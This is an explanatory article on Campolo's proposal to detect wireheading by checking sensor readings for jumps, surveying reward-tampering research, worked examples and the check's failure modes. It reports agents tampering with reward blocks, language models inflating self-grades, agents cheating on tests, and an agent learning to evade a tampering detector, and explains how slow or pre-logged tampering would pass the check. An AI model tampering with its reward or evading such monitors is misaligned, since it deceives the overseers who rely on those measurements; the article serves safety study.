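# Campolo's "Wireheading and discontinuity": looking for jumps in sensor readings to detect wireheading

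## What is wireheading, and why look for a test that detects only this?

Wireheading is when a learning machine collects high reward without doing its task, by interfering with the equipment that measures how well it is doing. On 18 February 2020, Michele Campolo published a short post, "Wireheading and discontinuity", on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where researchers discuss AI safety. Campolo proposes that interfering with a sensor will often make its readings jump, so checking whether the readings change continuously over time can expose some wireheading. The proposal concerns reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

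### From the world to the reward

Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step the agent receives a description of the current situation (the state) and picks an action. One step later it receives a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent learns by adjusting its policy to maximize the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward $k$ steps away weighted by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1.

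*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) used an office cleaning robot, now a stock example, to illustrate how AI systems go wrong. Suppose the robot earns reward whenever it sees no mess. The designer wants a clean office, but the reward depends on the office only indirectly. Light from the floor enters a camera, which produces an image. A program then looks for messes in the image, and its output becomes the reward.

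By convention, this whole chain lies outside the agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, counts a robot's sensing hardware as part of the environment. It also puts the computation of reward there, because that computation defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". Nothing enforces this convention in a real office, where the robot can bump the camera, cover it or switch it off.

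In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) used causal diagrams to work out when an agent has a reason to wirehead. An agent can gain reward by corrupting its observations if the reward depends on those observations, as it does in any physical machine, but not if the reward depends directly on the true state of the world. They also built small simulated grids containing a tile that replaced everything the agent saw with the most rewarding sight available. Agents with little computing power sometimes failed to use the tile, while those that planned far enough ahead used it consistently.

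A short calculation shows why. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, assume that rewards run from 0 to 1, that some tampering action always yields 1, and that honest work yields at most $r < 1$ per step. Tampering forever is then worth

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma},$$

which is the most that any policy can get. An agent that does one step of honest work and then the best it can gets at most $r + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least $1 - r$, which is positive whatever the discount factor, so the best policy by the agent's own measure never does honest work. The assumptions carry much of the weight here: tampering costs nothing, is always available and never brings a penalty.

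Africa and Ting then trained two small language models under conditions close to these, using each model's grade for its own answer as its reward. When Llama-3.1-8B graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside grader, both were about 0.20. A self-assigned grade is much easier to corrupt than a camera, since the model only has to write a higher number, but the experiment shows that ordinary training can lead a model to do this.

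### Wireheading within reward hacking

The word "wireheading" comes from experiments on rats in the 1950s. Olds and Milner put electrodes into the brain's pleasure centre, and the rats pressed the button that delivered the current until they forgot to eat and sleep (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*).

Campolo takes the definition of wireheading from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. An agent wireheads when it gets high reward by acting directly on its perception system, memory or reward channel, instead of doing what its designer wants. The cleaning robot does this if it closes its eyes, because it then sees no mess and collects full reward while the office stays dirty.

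Reward hacking is a broader category than wireheading and includes every way of getting high reward that the designer did not intend. Much of it involves no tampering. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that is rewarded for cleaning up messes, so it makes messes to clean, and another that is rewarded according to how much bleach it uses, so it pours bleach down the drain. In both cases the sensors work correctly, but the designer chose the wrong thing to reward.

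Campolo's usage is somewhat looser than that of the 2016 paper. Amodei and colleagues list the robot with closed eyes under "partially observed goals", and keep the word wireheading for agents that tamper with the physical implementation of their reward, such as a game-playing agent that interferes with the sensor counting its score. Where wireheading begins is still in dispute. Leo Gao's 2022 post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* separates four things that people call by the name:

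| Gao's term | What the agent does | What this could mean for the cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming, or reward hacking | Arranges the world so that the reward function gives a high value its creators did not intend | Spills rubbish in order to clean it up |
| Reward function input tampering | Feeds the reward function the inputs that a desirable world would produce | Covers its camera |
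| Reward function tampering | Changes the reward function | Rewrites the program that looks for messes |
| Wireheading | Tampers directly with the reward signal entering the learning algorithm | Writes the highest value into the memory cell that holds the reward |

Campolo's proposal is about reward function input tampering, for which Gao gives sensor tampering as an example. Gao would not call input tampering wireheading, but Campolo's definition of wireheading covers all three kinds of tampering. A check on sensor readings can't detect everything that this definition covers. For example, if a robot rewrites the program it uses to spot messes, its camera images remain accurate, so inspecting them won't reveal the tampering.

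Everitt and colleagues describe input tampering more exactly. The information that reaches the reward function is related to the features of the world that matter for the task. The designer expects this relationship to vary a little, as when a robot turns its head and its camera shows something different. Tampering means pushing the relationship beyond its intended range. In one of their examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. In another, an agent that earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area in effect tapes small pictures of diamonds to its own lens.

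### The argument for a separate treatment

Campolo first asks whether wireheading is worth treating separately from other reward hacking. If it is as hard to solve as reward hacking in general, researchers should work on the general problem, because a general solution would apply in more situations. But the best way to solve the general problem may be with a collection of solutions to special cases, each easier than the whole, and then wireheading is a sensible case to start with. Campolo leaves open which of these is true.

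The general problem remains open. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) told agents built on six frontier models that their work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, 33% of the agents cheated, before any had seen a teammate do it. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's review *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), current agents write fixed answers to the automated tests that check their work, or attack the tests themselves. The newest models may be better. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) relays a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

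Tampering plausibly needs its own remedies. Africa and Ting point out that preventing ordinary reward hacking requires a better description of the task, while preventing wireheading requires a system in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. Even a perfect description of a clean office doesn't help if the robot can blind the camera that checks whether the office is clean. Everitt and colleagues found at least one design principle against each kind of tampering they studied, but they did not solve the problem of specifying a good reward.

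Their remedy for input tampering, which they credit to Bill Hibbard, is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from its latest observation. A robot that shuts its eyes gains nothing, because it has no reason to believe that the mess has gone. The remedy works only if the observations sometimes reveal how the task is going and the reward function can read the agent's beliefs correctly. Still, it is progress on the special case without progress on the whole problem, which is what Campolo's argument requires.

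On the other hand, Amodei and colleagues thought that tampering with the reward's implementation was a particularly difficult form of reward hacking to avoid. But they were considering how to prevent tampering of every kind. Campolo aims only to detect it, and a test might only need to recognise crude tampering that damages or blocks a sensor.

### Why the general problem has no solution without assumptions

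For the difficulty of the general problem Campolo relies on a theorem from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Their model gives every state $s$ two rewards. The true reward $\dot R(s)$ measures what the designer cares about. The observed reward $\hat R(s)$ is the number that reaches the agent. A corruption function $C_s$ connects them:

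$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s)).$$

In an honest state $C_s$ leaves the true reward unchanged, but in a corrupt state it can alter the reward in any way. In the paper's example, water from the shower shorts out a household robot's reward sensor, which then gives its maximum reading for as long as the robot stands there, so in that state $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1. Misjudged objectives, broken sensors and deliberate tampering all fit the same equation, so Campolo treats the model as an adequate statement of reward hacking as a whole.

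To score a policy the authors use regret: how much less true reward it collects than the best policy would, if that best policy knew exactly which world it was in. Worst-case regret is the largest such shortfall over all the worlds that might be the real one. The No Free Lunch theorem says that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, then for any policy $\pi$

$$\text{worst-case regret of } \pi \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{the largest worst-case regret of any policy}.$$

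However cleverly an agent learns, its guarantee is at most twice as good as that of the worst policy available.

A robot with two states, the kitchen and the shower, is enough to show why. It observes reward 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, and two opposite worlds fit these observations:

| | Kitchen | Shower |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0 | 1 |
| True reward if both readings are honest | 0 | 1 |
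| True reward if both readings are reversed | 1 | 0 |

The robot sees the same numbers in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it spends a fraction $p$ of its time in the shower, and we ignore the time it takes to walk between the rooms, it falls short of the best policy by $1-p$ per step when the readings are accurate and by $p$ when they are reversed. One of these is always at least one half, so no policy can guarantee a smaller shortfall than that. Dividing its time equally guarantees one half, while staying in one room risks a shortfall of 1. More experience does not help, because no observation distinguishes the two worlds.

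The general proof works the same way. For any world with true reward $\dot R$, there is a mirror world with true reward $1 - \dot R$ and a corruption function that undoes the reversal, so the observed rewards are the same in both worlds. Over $t$ steps, a policy's expected true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, because if the corruption can take any form, the observed reward carries no information about the true one.

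To get positive results, they first assume that the designers have made certain states safe and that at most $q$ of the remaining states are corrupt. If $q = 1$, this rules out the reversed world in the table, which needs corruption in both rooms. Three possibilities remain: the readings are correct, the shower is really worth 0, or the kitchen is really worth 1. Limiting the corruption is not enough by itself, because they prove that even an agent that treats reward purely as evidence about the true reward can still suffer nearly the greatest possible regret.

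A second source of information can keep the robot from being misled. Suppose it can learn about the shower while standing in the kitchen, perhaps by asking a person there, and about the kitchen while standing in the shower. If it learns the same values in both rooms, 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower, and at most one room is corrupt, those values must be true. In general, the agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from a safe state, or from more than $2q$ states, since reports from uncorrupted states then outnumber those from corrupt ones.

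When no second source exists, some randomness helps. A "quantilising" agent picks at random among all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of going to the one with the highest. Its average regret is at most about 0.06 per step if good states are plentiful, the agent can stay in any state it chooses, and only one state in a thousand is corrupt. One experiment used a grid of 25 tiles, in which four tiles had a true reward of 0.9 and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. After a million steps, a standard learning algorithm averaged 0.924 in observed reward and 0.009 in true reward, while the best quantilising agent averaged 0.765 in true reward. With only one good tile, the best quantilising agent's average fell to 0.378, so the method depends heavily on good states outnumbering bad ones.

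The theorem needs some adjustment to apply to Campolo's case, because it concerns an agent trying to earn true reward and assumes that the agent knows which state it is in. Corruption of the signal about the state itself is one of the open questions listed alongside the theorem, and a covered camera causes exactly that. But the mirror-world reasoning applies just as well to an engineer who has only the sensor's readings. If tampering can produce any possible readings, then every honest record could also have come from tampering, and no test can tell the two apart.

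A useful test therefore needs some assumption about how corrupt signals differ from uncorrupted ones. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that the observed reward is always close to the true reward, but rejected this because all their examples violate it. In the shower example, the observed reward is 1 but the true reward may be 0. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) assumes instead that corrupt rewards are spikes relative to the rewards of nearby states. Campolo's assumption is about how readings change over time. The physical quantities that a sensor tracks, such as the position of a moving object, change continuously, but putting a hand over the lens usually makes the readings jump.

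## How does Campolo's continuity check work?

Campolo's post, published on 18 February 2020, treats a sensor's readings much as classical mechanics treats the path of a moving particle.

### The model

The agents discussed so far act in separate time steps. Campolo treats time as continuous because the idea concerns devices that deliver information in real time, such as the sensors of a self-driving car. The equations below are a reconstruction in standard notation, following the framework of Doya's *Reinforcement Learning In Continuous Time and Space* (2000). That framework deals with tasks such as driving and snowboarding, where coarse time steps make the control jerky and fine ones leave the agent with a huge number of situations to learn about.

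At each moment $t$, the state $s(t)$ is whatever data the sensor provides. For a distance sensor it is one number, and for a camera it is a long list of them. So the state in this model is a reading, which may or may not match the world. The agent chooses an action $a(t)$, and the reading and the action together determine how fast the reading changes:

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = f(s(t), a(t)).$$

In one of Doya's tests, the state is the angle and speed of a pendulum, and the action is the torque from a motor too weak to lift the pendulum in one go. $f$ describes the physics of the swinging pendulum. The agent can learn from its readings and rewards alone, without being given $f$.

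A policy $\pi$ chooses the action from the current reading, so $a(t) = \pi(s(t))$. The agent looks for the policy with the largest total of discounted reward,

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-t/\tau}\, r(s(t), a(t))\, dt,$$

where $r$ is the reward at each instant and the time constant $\tau$ measures the agent's patience. A reward $\tau$ seconds away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. This is the continuous version of the weights $\gamma^k$: if time moves in steps of length $\Delta t$, then $\gamma$ is approximately $e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$.

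### Why honest readings do not jump

Campolo expects $s(t)$ to be continuous, and the reason takes two lines to derive. Suppose the size of $f$ never exceeds some number $M$. This is the speed bound, the fastest rate at which an honest reading can change. The change in the reading between times $u$ and $t$ is the sum of all the small changes along the way:

$$s(t) - s(u) = \int_u^t f(s(v), a(v))\, dv, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |s(t) - s(u)| \le M\,|t-u|.$$

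As the two times approach each other, the right-hand side shrinks to zero, so the difference between the readings must also shrink to zero, which is what it means for the readings to be continuous.

The agent's actions can still change abruptly. Doya shows that as the penalty for using a motor falls to zero, his control rule becomes "bang-bang", switching suddenly between full power in one direction and full power in the other. At a switch, $f$ can jump from $M$ to $-M$. The reading then changes direction suddenly, as a ball does when it bounces off a wall, but it doesn't skip any values.

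If the readings jump, something in the model has failed, and no $f$ with a finite speed bound describes the sensor at that moment. For the cleaning robot, $f$ covers how the picture changes as the robot drives around the office, but not water on the lens. An engineer can tell that the model has failed from the readings and $M$ alone, without knowing $f$ or what the agent did. This is the main attraction of Campolo's proposal, because the engineer doesn't have to list in advance every way a robot might blind itself.

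A jump shows that the model has failed, but the model can also fail without one. A jump doesn't identify the cause of the failure, since wireheading and a loose cable could both produce one.

### The point on a line

Campolo illustrates the check with a line segment that has a sensor at one end. The agent is a point that moves forwards or backwards along the line at a limited speed, and the designer wants it to reach a target position. While the sensor works, its reading is the agent's position and the action is the agent's velocity, so the equation is $ds/dt = a(t)$. If the agent touches the sensor, the sensor malfunctions and returns an unpredictable value.

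Campolo notes that whether the agent learns to seek out the sensor instead of the target depends on the learning algorithm and on the values the sensor returns when touched. For an example with numbers that are not in the post, suppose the segment runs from 0 to 1, with the sensor at 0 and the target at 1. The agent's top speed is 0.1 per second, and its reward at each instant equals the sensor reading.

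The agent knows its position only through the sensor. If it touches the sensor and receives 0.7, its policy gets the same input as if it were standing at 0.7. A policy that moves forwards at 0.7 would therefore take it away from the sensor. To keep touching the sensor, it has to learn to move backwards whatever the reading. So the natural comparison is between always moving forwards and always moving backwards.

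In the long run, moving forwards earns 1 per second, and moving backwards earns the average of the false readings. A patient agent therefore earns more at the sensor if touching it produces error codes far above 1, but more at the target if the false readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1, since they then average 0.5.

An impatient agent can still prefer the sensor. Suppose the agent starts right beside the sensor. If it moves forwards, it reaches the target in ten seconds, and the discounted total is $0.1\tau^2(1 - e^{-10/\tau})$. Staying at the sensor is worth $0.5\tau$ on average. With $\tau = 10$ seconds, the totals are 6.3 for the target and 5 for the sensor, so the target is better, but with $\tau = 5$ seconds they are 2.2 and 2.5. The sensor is better once $\tau$ falls below about 6.3 seconds.

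The agent's best choice also depends on where it starts. If a sensor jams at 1 when touched, it gives the agent exactly as much reward as the target does, so the agent should go to whichever loses it less reward on the way. Even an extremely patient agent then gets more reward by going to the sensor if it starts within about 0.29 of it.

None of this has any effect until the agent touches the sensor and learns what happens. Doya's algorithms add random noise to the actions so that the agent explores, and reduce the noise as its performance improves. The agent is therefore most likely to touch the sensor by chance early in training. If the first few false readings happen to be high, it might also temporarily overestimate the value of touching the sensor.

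Whatever leads the agent to the sensor, its arrival should be obvious, because the readings fall steadily towards 0 as it approaches and then may jump, for example to 0.64. Campolo concludes that checking the continuity of $s$ easily exposes wireheading in every episode where it occurs. With perfect readings at every instant, this is almost exactly right, because wireheading would escape the check only if the first false reading were 0.

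### From continuity to a speed limit

Real sensors don't provide a reading at every instant, and strict continuity can't be tested on a finite list of readings, because joining the points with straight lines always produces a continuous curve. If one reading is 0.005 and the next, a tenth of a second later, is 0.64, the line between them is steep but still continuous.

The line's steepness reveals the tampering. The line climbs at more than 6 per second, but the agent can't move faster than 0.1. A working check therefore has to test the speed bound instead of continuity. A function that obeys such a bound is Lipschitz continuous, which is a stronger condition than ordinary continuity. To test for it, someone also has to work out how fast an untampered reading can change, which Campolo's version doesn't seem to require.

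Noise requires a further allowance. Suppose each reading $y_i$, taken at time $t_i$, is within $\varepsilon$ of the correct value. One reading may be too high by $\varepsilon$ and another too low by $\varepsilon$, so honest readings satisfy

$$|y_i - y_j| \le M\,|t_i - t_j| + 2\varepsilon.$$

Bula and Kreinovich, in *How to Check Continuity Based on Approximate Measurement Results*, derive a more general form of this condition and prove the converse. If every pair of readings passes, then some set of possible true values lies within the allowed noise of the readings and obeys the speed bound.

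We can see why by drawing a tent under each reading, with its peak $\varepsilon$ below the reading and its sides sloping down at the rate $M$, and then tracing the highest tent at every moment. This curve never changes faster than $M$. It can't pass more than $\varepsilon$ below any reading, because that reading has its own tent there. If it passed more than $\varepsilon$ above a reading, that reading and the one whose tent is highest there would have failed the test. The curve is therefore a possible honest history, so an engineer with only these assumptions and readings has no grounds for suspicion.

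Now add a clock and some noise to the example on the line. The sensor gives a reading every 0.1 seconds, with noise of up to 0.002 either way. Between one reading and the next, the agent can move at most $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, so consecutive honest readings differ by at most

$$0.01 + 2 \times 0.002 = 0.014.$$

Suppose the last genuine reading was 0.005, and the agent then touches the sensor, which returns a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. This false reading passes only if it is at most $0.005 + 0.014 = 0.019$, which happens 1.9% of the time. If the agent keeps touching the sensor and each value is independent of the last, the chance that the first two false readings both pass is about 1 in 2,300.

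How well the check works depends heavily on how often the sensor reports. These figures keep everything else in the example the same:

| Time between readings | Largest honest difference | Chance that the first false reading escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 seconds | 0.006 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.014 | 1.9% |
| 1 second | 0.104 | 10.9% |
| 10 seconds | 1.004 | 100% |

An honest agent can cross the whole segment in ten seconds, so if readings are that far apart, no value between 0 and 1 looks suspicious. Sampling faster soon stops helping, because the noise allowance stays at 0.004 however short the interval is. Doubling $M$ to 0.2 as a precaution raises the escape rate at 0.1-second intervals from 1.9% to 2.9%, while halving it would flag an honest agent travelling at full speed.

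Comparing only neighbouring readings would miss some false signals. A false signal could rise by 0.014 every tenth of a second, 40% faster than the agent can move, and still pass each of those comparisons. Comparing readings two steps apart would catch it, because they differ by 0.028 and the limit for that gap is 0.024. In this example, the check doesn't need to look back more than ten seconds, because beyond that the limit is wider than the whole range of readings.

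The same arithmetic applies to the self-driving car from the previous section, whose faulty GPS receiver places it at its destination. If the car's top speed is 50 metres per second, and a working receiver reports once a second with errors of up to 5 metres, then consecutive readings from that receiver are at most 60 metres apart. The check would easily detect a jump of several kilometres to the destination, but would miss a jump over the last 40 metres.

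A false signal can also pass the check by changing slowly. Suppose the readings on the line climb from 0.005 at 0.1 per second while the agent sits at the sensor. They reach 1 after just under ten seconds, and every pair of them passes, because an honest agent crossing the segment at full speed would produce the same record. The check limits how fast a false reading can move away from the last honest one, but not how far. In this example, the speed limit still removes much of the gain from tampering, because an agent whose false readings stay within the bound collects hardly more reward than it would have by going straight to the target.

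## When does the check raise a false alarm or miss tampering?

The speed bound assumes that a sensor reading can change only so fast without tampering. The first commenter on Campolo's post objected that discontinuities are common in real systems, and that much of robotics consists of dealing with contact forces, such as those that arise when a robot picks up an object. A force sensor in a robot's fingertip reads zero until the finger touches something, then jumps, even though nobody has tampered with it. The commenter suggested that Campolo look up "hybrid systems".

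### Honest readings that jump

A hybrid system is one that changes smoothly most of the time and abruptly at certain moments. The usual example is a bouncing ball, whose state consists of its height $h$ and its vertical velocity $v$. While the ball is in the air, gravity determines how both change (in metres and seconds):

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = v, \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = -9.8.$$

When the ball reaches the floor, with $h = 0$ and $v < 0$, a different rule takes over for an instant:

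$$h^+ = h, \qquad v^+ = -\lambda v.$$

The plus sign marks the value just after the bounce, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its speed that the ball keeps. So the velocity jumps at the bounce while the height stays continuous.

Suppose the ball falls from a height of one metre and $\lambda = 0.8$. It hits the floor at 4.4 metres per second and leaves it at 3.5. If a sensor reports the height 100 times a second, consecutive readings never differ by more than 4.4 centimetres, even across a bounce. If it reports the velocity instead, consecutive readings differ by about 0.1 metres per second during the flight and by almost 8 across the bounce. An engineer who sets the limit using velocity readings from the flight alone will get a false alarm every time the ball lands.

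Johnson, Burden and Koditschek (2015), who model robots that make and break contact with their surroundings, describe such jumps as an approximation to motion that is actually continuous, though possibly very fast. A real ball flattens against the floor and springs back, so there is a limit to how fast its velocity can change. But that limit is too high to be useful at this sampling rate. If the contact lasts two thousandths of a second, the velocity changes at about 4,000 metres per second per second, so genuine readings a hundredth of a second apart could differ by up to 40 metres per second. That is five times the ball's whole range of velocities. Using this limit would stop the false alarms, but the check would no longer detect any false reading within the normal range.

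Campolo admitted knowing almost nothing about robotics, but replied that in most cases there is some quantity whose discontinuity strongly suggests a problem. A robot arm is subject to sudden forces, but it still moves continuously through space. The ball's velocity may jump, but its position should not. The commenter accepted this.

The reply works for a sensor that measures position but helps less with one that measures velocity or force. An engineer could add up velocity readings over time to get a position, but adding up any bounded signal gives a continuous curve, so false velocities would produce a smooth false position. The engineer therefore has to measure a suitable quantity directly, which means working out for each sensor which quantities can jump without tampering. This makes the test somewhat less appealing, because it was meant to need little knowledge of the system.

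The commenter then asked about watching television, where a scene change alters the whole picture at once. Campolo had not considered this example and answered that the check does not always work.

Television is a harder case than contact forces because the cleaning robot's sensor is also a camera, and a camera measures brightness. Objects move continuously, but a pixel can go from dark to light between frames as the edge of a white door passes it, and a light switch changes every pixel at once. If somebody turns off the office lights, the robot's picture goes black about as abruptly as if the robot had covered its lens, and the check would raise an alarm either way. Campolo's earlier reply suggests estimating the robot's position from the images and checking that estimate for jumps instead. A television in the corner should hardly disturb the estimate, but darkness and a covered lens both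 would, so the engineer still couldn't tell those two apart.

### Tampering without a jump

The check compares readings with one another, so it needs at least one genuine reading to compare with the false ones. Suppose the cleaning robot's log starts over each morning, and the robot covered its lens the night before. The log then contains only identical black pictures, so the check finds no jump. The engineer could compare the first picture with a photograph of the office, but that is a separate test and requires knowing what the robot should see.

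Tampering can also be gradual. In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong (2019) imagines an AI that controls the weather and earns reward for increasing air pressure. It builds a small dome around each of the world's barometers and pumps in extra air instead of changing the weather. Armstrong counts this as a clear case of wireheading. The post doesn't discuss continuity, but the pressure in a dome rises gradually as air enters, so the barometer readings should climb without a jump.

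Whether the speed bound catches this depends on how fast the pump changes the pressure. Normal air pressure is about 1,000 hectopascals. Suppose real weather never changes it by more than 5 hectopascals an hour. A strong pump in a small dome would exceed that limit within seconds, but a weak one could add 50 hectopascals over ten hours without exceeding it.

Weather services have a milder version of this problem, because they must recognise bad readings from faulty instruments. NORDKLIM, a joint project of the Nordic weather services, describes methods that check a single station and methods that compare several. The single-station checks test, for instance, whether a value is within a plausible range and whether it has changed too much since the last one. Comparing stations would expose a dome around one barometer, because its readings would differ from those of its neighbours, but Armstrong's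 AI has put domes around all of them. A range test would at least limit how much reward the AI could gain.

In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a system learned its reward from people who watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that looked closer to the goal. One simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

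OpenAI did not publish the camera data, but the images probably changed no more abruptly than in a real grasp. The hand moved into view normally and the camera worked throughout, so the check would have found nothing. People disagree about whether the robot was wireheading, so this may not be a failure of the check. Africa and Ting cite the case as an example of reward hacking in which nobody manipulates the measurement itself. Under Campolo's broader definition, blocking the camera's view of the object arguably counts as acting on the perception system.

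*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) studies tampering in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. A standard simulation would send the agent its reward through a channel it cannot touch. REALab instead stores the reward as the distance, along one axis, between two blocks in the room that the agent can push, carry or throw.

At every step the program places one block, the offset block, at the distance that represents the current reward. It measures this distance from the original position of the other block, the base. If the agent moves the offset block, the reading is wrong only until the program next updates the block's position, but if the agent moves the base, all later readings are wrong too.

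Uesato, Kumar and colleagues trained agents in this world for *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020). Small apples were worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10 and ended the episode. A standard learning agent tampered in 78% of episodes. It ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them to new positions. Its average true reward was 1.0, compared with 14.8 for an agent that received the true rewards directly.

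Neither paper tests a continuity check, but the design suggests how one would perform. The honest reward is 0 at most steps, rises to 1 when the agent picks up a small apple, and falls back to 0 at the next step. Because honest readings jump with every apple, the limit would have to allow a change of 10 in a single step to avoid false alarms. An agent that walks off with the base block changes the reading only by the distance it covers in each step, which is probably well within that limit. Honest readings could therefore easily look more suspicious than this kind of tampering. Throwing the block would change the reading faster and might exceed the limit.

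An engineer would do better to watch the base block, which should never move. Campolo had this kind of quantity in mind in the reply about robot arms. However, watching the base would miss tampering with the offset block.

The REALab researchers tested for tampering more directly, by comparing the value the program wrote to the blocks with the value the agent then read. They counted an episode as tampering if the two ever differed by more than 10. They could do this because the simulation keeps a record of the correct value. Even so, the agent that received its true rewards directly, and so had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, crossed the threshold in 6% of episodes. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that merely fails to keep the mechanism in working order, and a jump in the readings would not distinguish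 them either.

### Campolo's reservations

Campolo's post lists several reservations. The first is that researchers use discrete environments more often than continuous ones. Language models are now the most prominent example. They produce text in separate pieces, and in Africa and Ting's experiment they received one reward for each complete answer.

Africa and Ting trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In the "Selfgrade" condition, the model's reward was its own grade. In a second condition, the reward was an outside score. In the "Honest" condition, the model graded its own answer, but the reward was still the outside score. Honest and Selfgrade used the same prompts, so any extra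 grade inflation under Selfgrade must come from using the grade as the reward.

On summaries, the average grade exceeded the average accuracy by about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest, on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of the overconfidence therefore occurred without any incentive. On film reviews, the gap was about 0.20 under Selfgrade and close to zero or negative under Honest. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right under Selfgrade, so inflating grades did not always mean abandoning the task.

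Could a continuity check have detected the inflation? The rounds come in order, so we can at least ask how much the grade changes from one to the next. But consecutive rounds involve different sums or different articles, and the quality of one answer puts no limit on the quality of the next. In arithmetic, an answer is either right or wrong, so an honest grade is either 1 or 0. If a model gets three-quarters of its answers right, and its mistakes fall at random, its honest grades will jump across the whole scale in

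$$2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 37.5\%$$

of consecutive pairs. A model that always awards itself full marks produces a flat line, which passes the check even with a speed bound of zero. The check would flag the honest model and clear the other one.

Averaging the grades over many rounds would remove most of these jumps, but a sudden rise in the average could come from either tampering or a model learning the task quickly. Africa and Ting could see the inflation because they had an outside measure of accuracy to compare with the grades. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied training in which a model judges answers without a reference answer. Such training relies on the model's verdict tracking correctness, and Zhou found that the verdict fails to do so for structural reasons. If Zhou is right, the engineer needs a second source of information about the answers and can't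 get it by studying how the grades vary over time.

Campolo also doubts that the method would scale to the most complex cases of wireheading, because an extremely intelligent agent could realise that someone was checking for continuity and adapt. Less intelligent agents may adapt too. If an alarm reduces the agent's reward during training, then training favours any tampering that doesn't set off the alarm, whether or not the agent understands why. Uesato and colleagues saw this happen with another kind of detector, a neural network trained to recognise tampering. It worked well on an agent that had trained without it, but an agent that trained against it eventually learned to get past it. An alarm that only alerts an engineer, and never feeds into training, should create less pressure to evade it.

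Campolo thinks the approach is better suited to detecting sensor damage than wireheading. Meteorologists already use similar tests for this purpose. *Proposal for Guidelines on Quality Control Procedures*, written for the World Meteorological Organization, includes basic checks of readings over time among its tests for raw data from automatic weather stations. These tests aim to remove errors caused by sensors and other devices. A failing sensor isn't rewarded for passing such a test and doesn't adapt to it.

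### Evidence of wireheading, but not its definition

Wireheading can happen without a jump, as with the AI that has a weak pump, and jumps can have other causes, such as someone switching off the office lights. So wireheading can't be defined as a discontinuity in the readings. Jumps can still help detect it if they are more common when the agent is tampering than when it isn't.

How useful the check is depends on how much more common jumps are during tampering than at other times. Suppose the cleaning robot covers its lens in one hour out of every thousand, always causing a jump, while light switches and other innocent causes produce a jump in one out of every hundred hours without tampering. The engineer can then expect alarms in about eleven of every thousand hours, only one of which involves tampering. An alarm alone is therefore weak evidence, but it raises the chance of tampering from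 one in a thousand to about one in eleven, and the engineer has eleven hours of recordings to examine instead of a thousand.

Campolo hopes the idea could eventually help researchers define wireheading formally. Any definition that mentions only the readings has a problem that Armstrong raised in an earlier post, *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder* (2019). Suppose an AI gets its reward when a person testing it presses a button, and it tricks the person into pressing it. If the developers wanted an honest assessment, this is wireheading. But if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the developers want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave, the AI has done what they wanted. The record of button presses is the same in both cases, so no feature of that record, including continuity, can distinguish them.

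*Defining AI wireheading* defines wireheading in terms of the designer's goal. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards the goal, it manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" that is meant to measure progress towards the goal, and the channel then no longer measures that progress. "Narrow" means much smaller than the thing being measured, as barometers are much smaller than the atmosphere. If the weather AI filled the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide to raise the pressure, it would be a disaster, but Armstrong would not call it wireheading, because the AI would have changed the atmosphere itself.

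Armstrong accepts that this leaves the boundary vague. Suppose the domes around the barometers grew until they merged into a single dome around the Earth. The small domes are clearly wireheading and the single dome clearly isn't, but no particular size marks the change. One commenter objected that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build medium-sized domes, since a small change in the goal can switch the best plan from one extreme to the other. This may be a good reason to expect few borderline cases in practice, but it doesn't settle whether a medium-sized dome would count as wireheading.

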